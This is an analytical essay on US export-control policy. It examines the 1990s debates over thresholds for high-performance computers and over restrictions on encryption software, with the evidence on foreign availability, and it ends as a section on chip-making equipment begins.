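Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on high-performance computers made sense only if three premises held: some important national-security problems required such computers, some countries of concern were capable of working on those problems, and governments could control the machines. A sensible threshold would then lie above the most powerful computer that governments could not control and below the computing power needed for the military uses they wanted to prevent.

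To find the lower limit, the authors considered six factors: a computer's physical size, its age, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many the manufacturer had sold, whether dealers sold it, and the price of its cheapest version. They treated controllability as a matter of degree, and considered a machine uncontrollable when tracking it cost more than government and industry would tolerate.

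Their main concern was a new kind of machine that linked several processors to a shared memory in one cabinet. The most powerful ones they considered uncontrollable in mid-1995 were the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series. Traditional supercomputers were large and expensive, and the manufacturer usually sold, installed and serviced each one itself. The new machines were more like office equipment. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand Challenge cabinets, many through other firms, and a buyer could run one for years with little help from the maker.

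Resale made the computers harder to track. Manufacturers replaced their models every 18 to 24 months, and owners then sold the old ones. One maker of high-end systems said customers removed half its machines within four years. The authors concluded that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, once many units were in use and a second-hand market had developed.

A customer could also buy a small version of a machine, which might fall below the threshold, and add processor boards later. In 1994 one Silicon Graphics machine cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. Most such machines had to be switched off while the boards were inserted, but the Cray CS6400 could accept new processors while running. Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident that they knew where nearly all their cabinets were, but they could not know how many processors each one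 contained.

The authors concluded from this that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in mid-1995. They expected that level to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The administration and GAO later gave the 7,500 figure as 7,000.

They were more cautious about clusters, groups of ordinary workstations joined by a network and working on one task. No one could control the workstations, the network equipment or the free software that coordinated them. But data moved between machines in a cluster ten to a hundred times less efficiently than within a single integrated computer. Clusters did well on jobs that divided into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and badly on problems such as weather prediction, where each part of the calculation repeatedly depends on results from the others. The authors therefore did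 not base their lower limit on clusters, although adding up the workstations' ratings would have produced a much higher one.

To find the upper limit, they reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications. One group, research and development uses, began at roughly 7,000 MTOPS. Another, military operations including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at 10,000. These figures match the 1996 limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in tier 3 and 10,000 for all buyers in tier 2.

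### GAO's objections to the evidence

On 16 September 1998 GAO published two reports about the 1996 change. The first examined the reasons for it. GAO agreed with the Stanford study that technology was changing quickly and that this would make computers harder to control. But it found no data to support the study's conclusion that machines at particular performance levels were already beyond control. The study had not calculated what tracking would cost, and its estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand.

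The definition of "uncontrollable" also allowed a government to make a machine uncontrollable by refusing to pay for controls. Senator Thad Cochran raised this possibility at the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Harold Johnson, who presented the two reports, agreed that the computers would clearly be uncontrollable if government and industry decided to spend nothing. He thought a proper judgement needed to compare the cost of control with the risk of doing without it.

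The study also did not examine its second premise. Commerce and Defense had asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use these computers for military purposes, but the study described only American uses. Its leader said the US government did not collect enough data on other countries. Defense told GAO that it had considered the risks in 1995 and that the study was one of many sources. GAO reviewed the four sources that officials identified and found no analysis of what particular countries would gain.

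Officials also could not document why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in tier 3, when their main study had found that computers up to at least twice that level could not be controlled. They told GAO that they had wanted to be conservative. That motive is reasonable and weakens the suspicion that computer companies had simply dictated the thresholds, but it also means that the administration kept export controls on machines that its own experts thought it could not control.

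### The search for foreign suppliers

In its second report, GAO used the statute's description of foreign availability to examine whether tier 3 countries could buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS without restriction from non-US sources. It found very few possible suppliers.

| Supplier | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Three Japanese companies | The only global competitors. Two reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and the third reported sales by region, so GAO could not tell. |
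| One German company | Sold mainly in Europe, with a small number of sales to tier 3 countries |
| One British company | Had never sold a system outside the European Union |
| China | Machines believed to reach about 2,500 MTOPS; American officials could not confirm a claim of 13,000 |
| India | Machines believed to reach about 2,000 MTOPS |
| Russia | Had never built a machine faster than 2,000 MTOPS, according to an Energy Department official |

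Japan and Germany also controlled exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to specified destinations. A buyer in China would still have faced export controls when buying from a German firm. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales outside the United States and competed mainly with one another. None of the firms GAO interviewed reported losing a sale in a tier 3 country to a foreign rival. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction.

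The lack of lost sales is weaker evidence than it seems. By 1998 American firms had been free to sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in tier 3 for more than two years, so over most of the range GAO was studying, the American control gave those buyers little reason to look for suppliers in other countries. Silicon Graphics, which by then included Cray, refused to meet GAO's investigators because of a criminal investigation, so the interviews left out the maker of the machines of most concern in the Stanford study. GAO also identified the controls that Japan had in force but did not check how well Japan enforced them.

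Evidence besides the interviews also supports the broader finding. A Commerce Department study of June 1995, completed before the change, had found that American manufacturers led the world market, followed by the Japanese, and that European companies were not competitive outside Europe. Goodman and colleagues had reached a similar view of Russia, China and India. All three increasingly built their machines around Western processors, and the most powerful computers foreign users could readily obtain were now likely to be Western.

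The Stanford study and GAO largely agreed about who made the computers but disagreed about whether a computer counted as available to a country that obtained it from the United States, directly or through dealers.

### Foreign and worldwide availability

In its reply, the Commerce Department called foreign availability a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in global markets with porous borders. It preferred to ask whether computers were widely available worldwide, regardless of who made them. It estimated that tens of thousands or even millions of systems were already in use, and argued that licence requirements could not stop diversion unless officials set limits they could enforce.

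GAO answered that the threats to American security had changed but not disappeared, and that foreign availability was still in the statute and the regulations. Commerce itself had told Congress in March 1998 that "the key to effective export controls is setting control levels above foreign availability". By August it had changed the wording to refer to items widely available throughout the world. When GAO asked for evidence of millions of installed machines, Commerce provided none.

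The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US government body that also commented on the reports, objected even to the March statement, saying it was Commerce's position and not the whole executive branch's. The agency thought foreign availability was hard to determine for these computers. It also noted that the United States helped create that availability by exporting computers and parts.

India's experience supports the agency's point but complicates it, because American chips made India's own computers possible while American restrictions on whole computers gave India a reason to build them. The United States allowed India's weather bureau to install a Cray supercomputer in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. According to Goodman and colleagues, the cost of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them led Indian engineers to build their own.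 They used commercial chips, including Intel's, and later sold some of the machines to Russia and other countries.

Whether there was foreign availability above 2,000 MTOPS in 1998 depends on which products count. If only foreign products count, as the statute provides, there was none, and the rule gave no one grounds to demand decontrol. If American products count too, every successful American computer will eventually qualify for decontrol. Under the Stanford study's two-year estimate, a government that let companies sell a new computer freely in 1996 could cite its wide distribution in 1998 as a reason to stop controlling it.

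There is still a good argument for counting American products. A control on exports to China has to deal with computers already in Germany, and it makes no practical difference to a Chinese buyer where a second-hand machine was made. German officials told GAO that the exporter was responsible for knowing American re-export rules, and foreign governments said they did not enforce those rules on unlicensed American computers. GAO could not determine whether buyers in tier 1 countries were improperly reselling machines. Preventing such resales would have required the United States to track computers across Western Europe and Japan, its largest markets.

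The statute's narrower test makes the most sense for new computers, because American firms could stop supplying them and customers in other countries had few alternatives. A country that can get only older machines from dealers will stay behind as long as performance improves quickly, and it may have trouble getting spare parts and support. Worldwide availability is more useful for deciding how to treat machines that manufacturers have already sold in large numbers. Commerce used worldwide availability for both kinds of machine, without showing how many of the older ones had reached the countries it was worried about.

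At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, Cochran asked whether, if American companies dominated overseas sales, these computers could be widely available abroad only if the United States chose not to control them. Johnson replied, "Not on an unrestricted basis." He seems to have meant that buyers might get some machines anyway but would not have free access to them. He also conceded that computers below 2,000 MTOPS were probably widely available, though he had no data.

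### Exports after the change

Commerce approved 395 licence applications for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. It denied one application in 1995 and six in 1997. Since there was only one denial in 1995, the old system had presumably limited exports less by refusing licences than by delaying them, attaching conditions and discouraging companies from proposing sales.

American companies exported 3,967 computers above 2,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997, according to GAO. Most went to allies, but 220 went to tier 3 countries, including 77 to China, 28 to Russia and 19 to India. None of the exports to China or India had an individual licence. In fiscal year 1995, tier 3 countries received only 25 computers above the old limit of 1,500 MTOPS. GAO cautioned that the policy change might not explain all of the increase. Faster technology must have accounted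 for some of it, since more models exceeded 2,000 MTOPS each year.

A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 American computers without the required licences. On 31 July 1998 IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The 1996 rules had raised the licensing threshold but still required a licence for such a buyer. However, the government had made exporters responsible for screening customers, and some industry and government officials thought companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers, particularly in China.

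The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The government then had 10 days to object. Commerce also had to check each of these computers after delivery.

The checks had limited value. An embassy official could confirm that a computer was where the exporter said it was, but usually lacked the training to find out how it was being used or whether someone had added processors. China had not allowed such visits, though it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998.

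The House Committee on National Security also ordered the analysis that the administration had not done in 1995. The Energy Department finished its part, on nuclear weapons, in June 1998. It found that the value of a high-performance computer depended on the weapon's complexity and, even more, on how much good test data a country had. China's programme stood to gain most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan might now make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS because they had data from their tests that May. Russia had tested so much that it would gain less, although the computers could increase its confidence in its existing weapons. A new nuclear state would probably build only simple bombs, for which personal computers were good enough.

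These findings are a serious problem for the 1996 policy. Most of the 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS range was below the level the Stanford study identified as controllable, and civilian buyers in India and Pakistan could get such machines without a licence. But Johnson thought computers below 2,000 MTOPS, the bottom third of that range, were probably already widely available, so tighter controls could have prevented only part of the gain. Energy Department scientists had gathered information on these uses before the 1996 change, but Commerce said policymakers never received it.

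The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of an investigation into China's acquisition of American technology, judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons applications and that workstations recently acquired from the United States had greatly increased its computing power. GAO had not examined how Chinese buyers were using the 77 machines it counted, so its figures neither confirm nor refute that judgement.

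### Later thresholds and the Stanford forecast

Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which became much of the basis for further changes to the controls in 1999. In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised the limit for tier 3 from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the level at which the United States and Japan had defined a supercomputer in 1991. In 2006 Commerce replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts calculations on long decimal numbers and weights them by type of processor.

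The rise in these limits is poor evidence of what governments could control, although it seems to support the Stanford study's forecast that the uncontrollable level would pass 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the 1990s. The limits were policy decisions, and the Stanford work influenced some of them. The Pentium II is better evidence. It gave an ordinary personal computer of 1998 a rating of 408 MTOPS, more than twice the 195 that had defined a supercomputer until early 1994. No government could have kept a limit of 195, and at that rate of progress 2,000 would not have lasted much longer. The study was right that officials had to review the threshold every year or so.

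They were also right to take clusters seriously, despite leaving them out of the calculation. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defines a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers. By that definition, someone can combine uncontrolled parts into a computer powerful enough to fall under export controls.

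Their specific claims about 1995 and 1997 remain unproven. Later growth does not show that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1995, because a computer that was common in 2000 may have been quite easy to track five years earlier. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which countries of concern had secretly upgraded American machines. The agencies had none, but upgrades could have gone unnoticed because few inspectors could have recognised one. The 1998 Stanford study itself proposed that officials judge each computer by the highest performance its owner could reach by upgrading it, not by its performance when exported. GAO observed that this would make the machines controllable again. If a change in licensing procedure could do that, the 1995 estimate depended partly on how the government ran its controls, and not only on the technology.

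The dispute was therefore about a few years of delay, and those years may have mattered. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, and the Energy Department thought computers would help China's weapons programme most if China could no longer test. A control that kept machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS scarce in China until 2000 would have had some value even if every Chinese office had such a computer by 2005. Neither Stanford nor GAO estimated how long a delay the United States could achieve or what it would cost.

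Congress tried to get that kind of estimate through the 1998 defence authorisation act. Before raising the threshold, the President had to report on whether computers at the new level were available from foreign countries, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect national security. GAO reviewed the report for the 2002 increase and found that it did not adequately address these questions. The administration was still relying on the wide distribution of computing technology eight years after COCOM ended, although Congress had asked about foreign suppliers.

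## Encryption software, 1993 to 2000

While the Clinton administration was relaxing export controls on powerful computers, it was defending strict ones on encryption, which scrambles messages and files so that only someone with the right key can read them. Foreign suppliers of encryption were much easier to find. GAO identified only a handful of possible foreign sources of high-performance computers, whereas an industry survey had listed 264 foreign encryption products by October 1993. The government still kept strong encryption under control for six more years, and in 1996 President Clinton stopped applying the foreign availability rule to it.

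### What the United States controlled and why

An encryption program scrambles a message using an algorithm, or mathematical procedure, and a key, which is a string of bits. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm can try every key until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so searching for a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as searching for a 40-bit one. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that a 40-bit key was broken in 3.5 hours in January 1997, and that a privacy group later used nearly 100,000 personal computers to break a 56-bit key in just over 22 hours. Nobody had publicly broken a 128-bit key. Officials and companies treated key length as a measure of strength, although a long key gives little protection if the program handles it insecurely.

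The best-known algorithm was the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977 with a 56-bit key. The government intended DES for hardware, but programmers around the world soon wrote software versions. Triple DES, which applies the algorithm three times, was much stronger.

Until late 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption as a munition. It generally allowed exports with keys of up to 40 bits and made exceptions for banks and for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Americans could use or import encryption of any strength. But few software companies wanted to write a separate, weaker version for export, so the export limit also limited the strength of what they sold to Americans.

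The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted the export control because it intercepts foreign communications and wanted them to stay readable. The Justice Department and the FBI wanted it so that police with a wiretap order or search warrant could read what they collected. The police could accept strong encryption if someone kept a spare key and handed it over under a court order. That arrangement would presumably have helped the NSA much less, since few foreign governments would leave a spare key where Americans could get it.

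The Clinton administration tried for years to make it normal for a third party to hold spare copies of encryption keys. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for government telephones, with two government agencies each holding part of every key. It hoped companies would adopt the chip too, but they objected strongly to the government holding keys. Later versions of the plan relied on private organizations to hold the keys, and officials renamed the idea "key recovery".

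The industry argued that the controls failed at their purpose and cost American firms business. Stephen Walker, president of the security company Trusted Information Systems, made this case to a House subcommittee in October 1993. He said that American companies held 75 per cent of the world market for packaged software, and that customers who wanted good encryption were turning to foreign suppliers (Walker 1993).

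### Four studies of the foreign supply

Walker's company had begun surveying encryption products that spring for the Software Publishers Association, the trade group he was also representing at the hearing. It continued the survey until December 1997. The Commerce Department and the NSA did their own study, and William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, described its methods to the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (Reinsch 1996). The National Research Council, which had recommended freeing most computers from export controls in 1988, published a report on encryption policy in May 1996. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues 1999), a George Washington University study, updated the survey by Walker's company.

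| Study | Sponsor | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, 1993 to 1997 | Begun for a software trade association | Product literature, trade press, requests on the internet, calls to sellers, some test purchases | 264 foreign products from 21 countries by October 1993; 656 from 29 countries by December 1997 |
| Commerce and NSA, July 1995 | US government | Reports from 31 embassies; NSA tests of 28 foreign programs; a questionnaire to about 200 firms, of which 36 replied | American firms dominated the market, foreign quality varied, and every major producer country controlled exports to some extent |
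| National Research Council, May 1996 | Expert committee | Review of policy | Relax the controls gradually but keep some; allow exports of DES |
| Hoffman and colleagues, June 1999 | Partly funded by Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group | Web searches, trade guides, calls for information on mailing lists | 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 with strong algorithms |

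Walker's company had a commercial interest in the result, because it sold encryption products and couldn't export its secure email program even to the British Ministry of Defence. But the survey named the products and the companies, so anyone could check it. The team also bought some of the products. DES-based programs ordered from Britain, Denmark, Germany and Israel arrived within days, and Walker called them first-rate.

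Those purchases show what an American customer could buy. The British program's distributor in Bahrain refused the team's order because they were outside his sales area. Walker guessed that allied governments let companies ship freely to any country that COCOM did not restrict. If he was right, the test is little evidence of what a buyer in Libya could have ordered. However, versions of DES and the popular free program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) were already on the internet, where no distributor had to approve the customer.

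The Commerce and NSA study looked more closely at how people bought software. It separated general-purpose programs that included some encryption, such as word processors and databases, from products whose main function was security. American companies had few serious foreign competitors in general-purpose software. Most of their programs used keys of 40 bits or less, so companies could export them without prior approval, and buyers paid little attention to the encryption because they chose the programs for their main function. Foreign companies did compete in security products, often with an advantage in their home markets. Many American security firms sold only in the United States because a weakened product was hardly worth offering abroad.

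The NSA had an interest in the matter because it wanted the controls to stay. According to the Commerce Department's press release, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*, some of the 28 foreign programs were less secure than advertised, but the release did not give a number. The finding that all the major producer countries had export controls also needs qualifying. Reinsch told the Senate that licensing practices varied widely, and that some countries apparently allowed DES exports to the United States more freely than the United States allowed DES exports to them. Walker's purchases had suggested the same.

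The National Research Council committee thought that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its benefits outweighed its disadvantages, but it did not conclude that the government should end export controls at once. It called key escrow, later called key recovery, an unproven technology that the government should experiment with but not promote aggressively.

The George Washington University survey counted 149 more foreign products than the previous survey 18 months earlier, an increase of 22 per cent. Britain had a total of 139 products and Germany 104. Two of the researchers had worked on the original survey, so this one was not an independent check, and some of the growth probably came from better searching. For example, Mexico's total rose from one product to six because the team found one company that had existed since 1996.

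Only about a fifth of the 805 products definitely used an algorithm that Hoffman and colleagues classed as strong, such as Triple DES or the Swiss-designed IDEA. Many of the others used ordinary DES. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, based on the many foreign products their partner laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years, but they did not publish test results.

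Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the count long after the controls had eased. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) they listed 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. They found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products. Like the earlier counts, the survey gives a good picture of which products were available, but it doesn't measure how well each one worked or how many people used it.

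### Why a count of products could not settle the argument

Under the foreign availability rule, whether two products are comparable depends partly on why the United States controls the item. The NSA wanted to read messages, and it might still be able to read those sent with a foreign program that claimed to use DES but contained a serious mistake. Such a program was therefore not comparable. Customers couldn't see the mistake, and the Commerce and NSA study found that they sometimes chose such a product over an American one that looked weaker, so an American company could lose a sale without the NSA losing any information.

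Quantity is also an awkward test for software. Officials could at least try to compare foreign production of wafer saws or personal computers with the Soviet military's needs. But anyone can copy a program at almost no cost, so one good foreign program could in principle supply every army in the world. It would be more useful to know how many people will install the program and use it properly, but none of the surveys measured that.

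At a June 1999 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), NSA deputy director Barbara McNamara testified that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted. She said encryption had traditionally meant cumbersome hardware that governments and armies used, but it was moving into ordinary software, and adversaries who had never bothered with it would soon have it. She also said foreign products were often less widely used, less secure and harder to use than people claimed.

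She worried about encryption that everyone would use without thinking about it. A drug trafficker might never look for a Swiss encryption program, but his email would be unreadable if his American email software encrypted it automatically. She was not worried about one terrorist who bought a strong program in Europe. "We can always solve an individual problem with an individual solution," she said.

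This is a good argument, and the industry's surveys did not refute it. It also explains how export controls could still work even with hundreds of foreign products on sale. American companies made most of the world's general-purpose software, so the US government could influence how much encryption ordinary people had without stopping anyone who looked for more.

The argument also had weaknesses. The NSA offered to support it only in a classified briefing, so outsiders could not judge how much intelligence was at stake. Foreign companies were also learning to strengthen American software after its sale. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a product for banks and other companies whose customers had export browsers limited to 40-bit keys. The product routed the browsers' traffic through Baltimore's own programs, which used 128-bit keys.

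The law enforcement case was harder to defend. Senator John Ashcroft asked whether a terrorist group could buy encryption from the German company Siemens and use it to exchange messages with people in the United States without breaking American law. Reinsch said it could, and that the policy had never been meant to prevent this. The government hoped that encryption it could read would become the market standard, so that some criminals would use it along with everyone else. That might catch careless criminals, but the Justice Department talked most about terrorists and organised drug traffickers, who had the strongest reasons to take precautions.

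The PROTECT Act, the bill before the committee, would have allowed the export of a strong encryption product if a comparable foreign one was going to be available within 12 months. This was looser than the Commerce Department's rule, which counts only products that buyers can already get. McNamara objected that the bill would base policy on guesses about the market. James Robinson of the Justice Department added that a foreign product might match an American one in key length but serve a different purpose, cost more or have few users.

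Reinsch told the Senate Commerce Committee that if foreign availability were the deciding test, there would be no controls on machine tools, chip-making technology or ingredients for chemical weapons. He also complained that Congress had spent a year telling him that foreign availability was "not the last word" on satellites and computers. His own department had also been inconsistent, since less than a year earlier it had defended looser controls on computers by pointing to their worldwide availability.

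### Executive Order 13026

Before 1996, the foreign availability rule did not apply to strong encryption, because the rule covered the Commerce Department's controls and strong encryption was on the State Department's munitions list. This changed when Clinton decided to transfer commercial encryption to Commerce. An exporter could then have filed a foreign availability claim with Walker's list of products attached, and Commerce would have had to find reliable evidence against it.

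Clinton closed this route on 15 November 1996 with Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996). The order stated that exports could harm national security and foreign policy "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. It therefore made the foreign availability provisions of the 1979 Act, and the regulations based on them, inapplicable to the transferred products. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products when deciding on a licence or a control, but was not required to act on them. Clinton gave Congress much the same explanation for the exclusion in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (Clinton, 1996).

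His second reason was that nobody could examine the facts about foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. This is less convincing as a general claim. Foreign companies advertised their products openly, and the National Research Council committee had concluded six months earlier that people could debate encryption policy adequately without classified information. The secret part was presumably which foreign products the NSA could break, which matters a great deal for judging the products' quality but has no bearing on whether they existed.

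The order went further than the national security override in the 1985 law, because it had no time limit and did not require Clinton to try to end the foreign supply. After the 1979 Act lapsed in August 1994, the regulations depended on emergency powers, which may have made it easier for him to set part of them aside.

The foreign availability argument also failed in court. In *Karn*, a man who wanted to export a disk of encryption code argued that the same algorithms were already widely available abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a federal court in Washington replied that assessing the harm from spreading encryption was a foreign policy judgement, which it would not second-guess.

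The government kept the exclusion as it relaxed the controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) repeated the President's words from 1996 in the same chapter that described the looser policy. The Commerce Department's foreign availability regulation still excludes these encryption items. None of the relaxations was therefore based on a finding of foreign availability.

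### Source code on paper and on disk

The *Karn* case began because the State Department allowed the export of a book containing encryption source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but not of a disk containing the same code. It reasoned that a foreign intelligence service could use the code more easily from a disk. The Commerce Department made the same distinction for Peter Junger, a law professor, who could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to post the programs on his website. Clinton's order stated the principle behind this treatment, which was that the government should control encryption software for what it could do, regardless of any information it conveyed.

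The exception for print benefited scholars but left a large gap in the control. Typing or scanning a book takes time, but only one team has to do it, and only once. In March 1998 an American company, Network Associates, announced that a Swiss firm had written a version of PGP from specifications in a published book, without technical help from Network Associates. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name. PGP used 128-bit keys and had no key recovery, so Network Associates could not have exported it directly. The new version was written abroad, but its design was American and had left the United States legally.

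The distinction also led to lawsuits, because Americans have a constitutional right to publish. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to share his encryption code and argued that requiring him to get a licence first was censorship. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, while the dissenting judge answered that most people use it to protect their communications. At the end of September the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case.

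The Commerce Department settled much of the practical dispute in January 2000 by issuing rules that made source code easier to export. The following month it told Bernstein that he could post his program on his website. In April another appeals court ruled in Junger's case that the Constitution protects source code as speech, though it accepted that national security might still justify some regulation. The government thus treated published code more leniently than other encryption, as it later did with published AI model weights.

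### Why the controls relaxed

The government loosened the controls in five steps. At each one it kept stricter rules for a group of embargoed or terrorist-supporting countries.

| Rules issued | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | Any key length with key recovery; 56-bit keys without it for two years, if the company promised to develop a key recovery product |
| May 1997 | Any key length for products designed specifically for financial transactions |
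| December 1998 | 56-bit keys without a key recovery promise; longer keys for banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries, and for American companies' subsidiaries |
| January 2000, announced in September 1999 | Any key length for non-government users, and retail products for any user, after a technical review |
| October 2000 | Fewer formalities for exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union |

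The failure of key recovery probably did the most to undermine the policy. The 1996 rules used export licences to persuade companies to build spare keys into their products, and more than 60 companies submitted plans. Businesses had some demand for spare keys, since they need to read their own files when an employee loses a key. But police and intelligence agencies also wanted access to phone calls and email in transit, for which hardly anyone needs a spare key. In September 1998 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department warned that foreign customers were hearing that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. That year Commerce Secretary William Daley said the policy was right but its implementation was a failure. The administration's December 1998 rules dropped the requirement to develop key recovery but kept a limit on key length, which no longer served the original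 plan.

Demand for encryption also grew quickly. The number of computers connected to the internet rose from 5.8 million in January 1995 to 43.2 million four years later, and people were starting to bank and shop online. Ordinary companies now needed strong encryption to sell things. The administration lifted the controls for banks first, partly because they had a record of cooperating with the authorities. Public demonstrations that computers could break 56-bit keys then made the new limit hard to defend almost as soon as it took effect.

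Congress never passed a law on encryption exports, but it came close enough to worry the administration. The SAFE Act, a House bill to free most encryption from export controls, had 258 sponsors, well over half the House. Two of the five committees that considered it rewrote it to allow strict controls, and the House never voted on it. A Senate committee approved the PROTECT Act on 23 June 1999, and the administration announced its largest relaxation less than three months later. Officials consistently said they preferred regulations to legislation. They satisfied most of the industry by changing the rules themselves, and they kept the power to reverse those changes.

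The lawsuits added to the pressure to relax export controls. Bernstein's case was about source code, but the appeals panel said it could not separate the regulations' source code provisions from the rest, so its ruling threatened the whole system. The government was still fighting the case when it announced the new policy in September 1999. The court agreed to rehear the case two weeks later, so officials could not yet have known that the ruling would be withdrawn.

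The allies' influence is less clear. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to extend their export controls to mass-market encryption software with keys of more than 64 bits, closing what American officials called a loophole. The agreement looked like a success for the United States and made foreign supply seem less threatening. But each government could still approve such exports, and several European governments were encouraging their citizens to use strong encryption. Reinsch said in June 1999 that the European Union was moving away from key recovery. McNamara promised that the administration's September review would look at what foreign governments were doing.

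Foreign supply clearly contributed to the loosening of export controls, but it cannot explain the timing. Walker told Congress about 264 foreign products in 1993, yet the general limit stayed at 40 bits for the next three years. Most software buyers did not care much about encryption then, so foreign products alone did not move the administration. Those products became a serious commercial threat once millions of customers wanted encryption.

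The surveys also influenced politicians. Senator John Kerry, who had been cautious about relaxing the controls, cited the 805 products at the June 1999 hearing. He said he had changed his mind because strong encryption was increasingly available abroad and the United States could no longer shape the market alone. The foreign availability rule would have given the surveys a direct legal effect. Without it, they could serve only as evidence in the policy debate, and they seem to have mattered less than the growth of online commerce and the collapse of the key recovery plan.

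### What the control delayed and what it cost

The best public evidence that the control worked comes from the 1995 study by Commerce and the NSA. They concluded that export controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the growth of the international market for encryption software, and that the American controls may have discouraged companies from building better security into general-purpose programs. McNamara said in 1999 that many communications were still unencrypted, which is consistent with a lasting effect.

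The export control probably delayed strong encryption in everyday software by several years, though nobody has published an estimate of how many. Encryption was also held back because it was awkward to use, few people had the systems needed to exchange keys with strangers, and most customers were buying a word processor or a database rather than security. Only the NSA could know what intelligence it gained during the delay.

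The commercial cost is almost as uncertain. The Economic Strategy Institute, a research organisation, estimated in 1998 that existing policies, if unchanged, would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, including indirect effects. The government relaxed the policy within two years, so the forecast does not measure an actual loss.

There is little direct evidence of lost sales. Walker listed examples from the trade association's members, including one company that had lost two sales in Western Europe, together worth about $80 million, because it could not export the encryption built into a larger computer system. He admitted that he had only anecdotes. When the government later requested figures from about 200 firms, only 36 replied. Reinsch was disappointed by the response and concluded that many companies were unwilling or unable to put a number on the damage.

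In fiscal year 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration approved 1,517 encryption licences worth about $3.7 billion and denied 20 applications worth about $13 million. These figures do not show the full burden of the controls, because they leave out companies that never applied. Walker said that many companies had stopped trying and that some foreign customers no longer bothered to ask. His own firm produced a 40-bit version of its email program and got permission to export it, but found no customers for it. The firm then hired British scientists to write the stronger version again in Britain.

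Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, is the clearest example of a foreign company that grew with the help of US export controls. It sold software for internet banking and entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. By September 1998, according to the Commerce Department's advisory committee, it had 250 employees, half the European market for internet banking and enough American customers to support an office of 20 people. Encryption accounted for at most a tenth of its revenue. The controls had helped it enter the much larger business of internet banking software, which it kept after the United States began relaxing export controls on encryption for banks in 1997.

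Critics of the policy chose Brokat as an example, and one success does not show how common such cases were. Some foreign rivals did see American law as a selling point. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, advertised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions." Hoffman and colleagues found other foreign companies suggesting on their websites that buying American meant red tape and weak encryption.

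Export controls also weakened ordinary users' security, a harm that none of the estimates measured directly. Because companies preferred to sell one version everywhere, many Americans used software with weaker encryption than the law allowed them to have. Foreign customers of American companies often could not get a stronger version. Their messages and files were easier for the NSA to read, and also for criminals and other governments.

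## Chip-making tools and AI chips, 2014 to 2026

The foreign availability procedure survived the encryption dispute, but exporters hardly used it. In July 2014 SEMI, an international trade association for companies that supply chip makers, petitioned the Bureau of Industry and Security over the export control on a type of etching machine. The resulting assessment was the first of its kind in more than 20 years, according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling*. SEMI won, and the United States dropped the control in 2016. By October 2023 it had put dry etching machines back on the control list, this time because of their role in making more advanced chips.

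### The petition and the evidence

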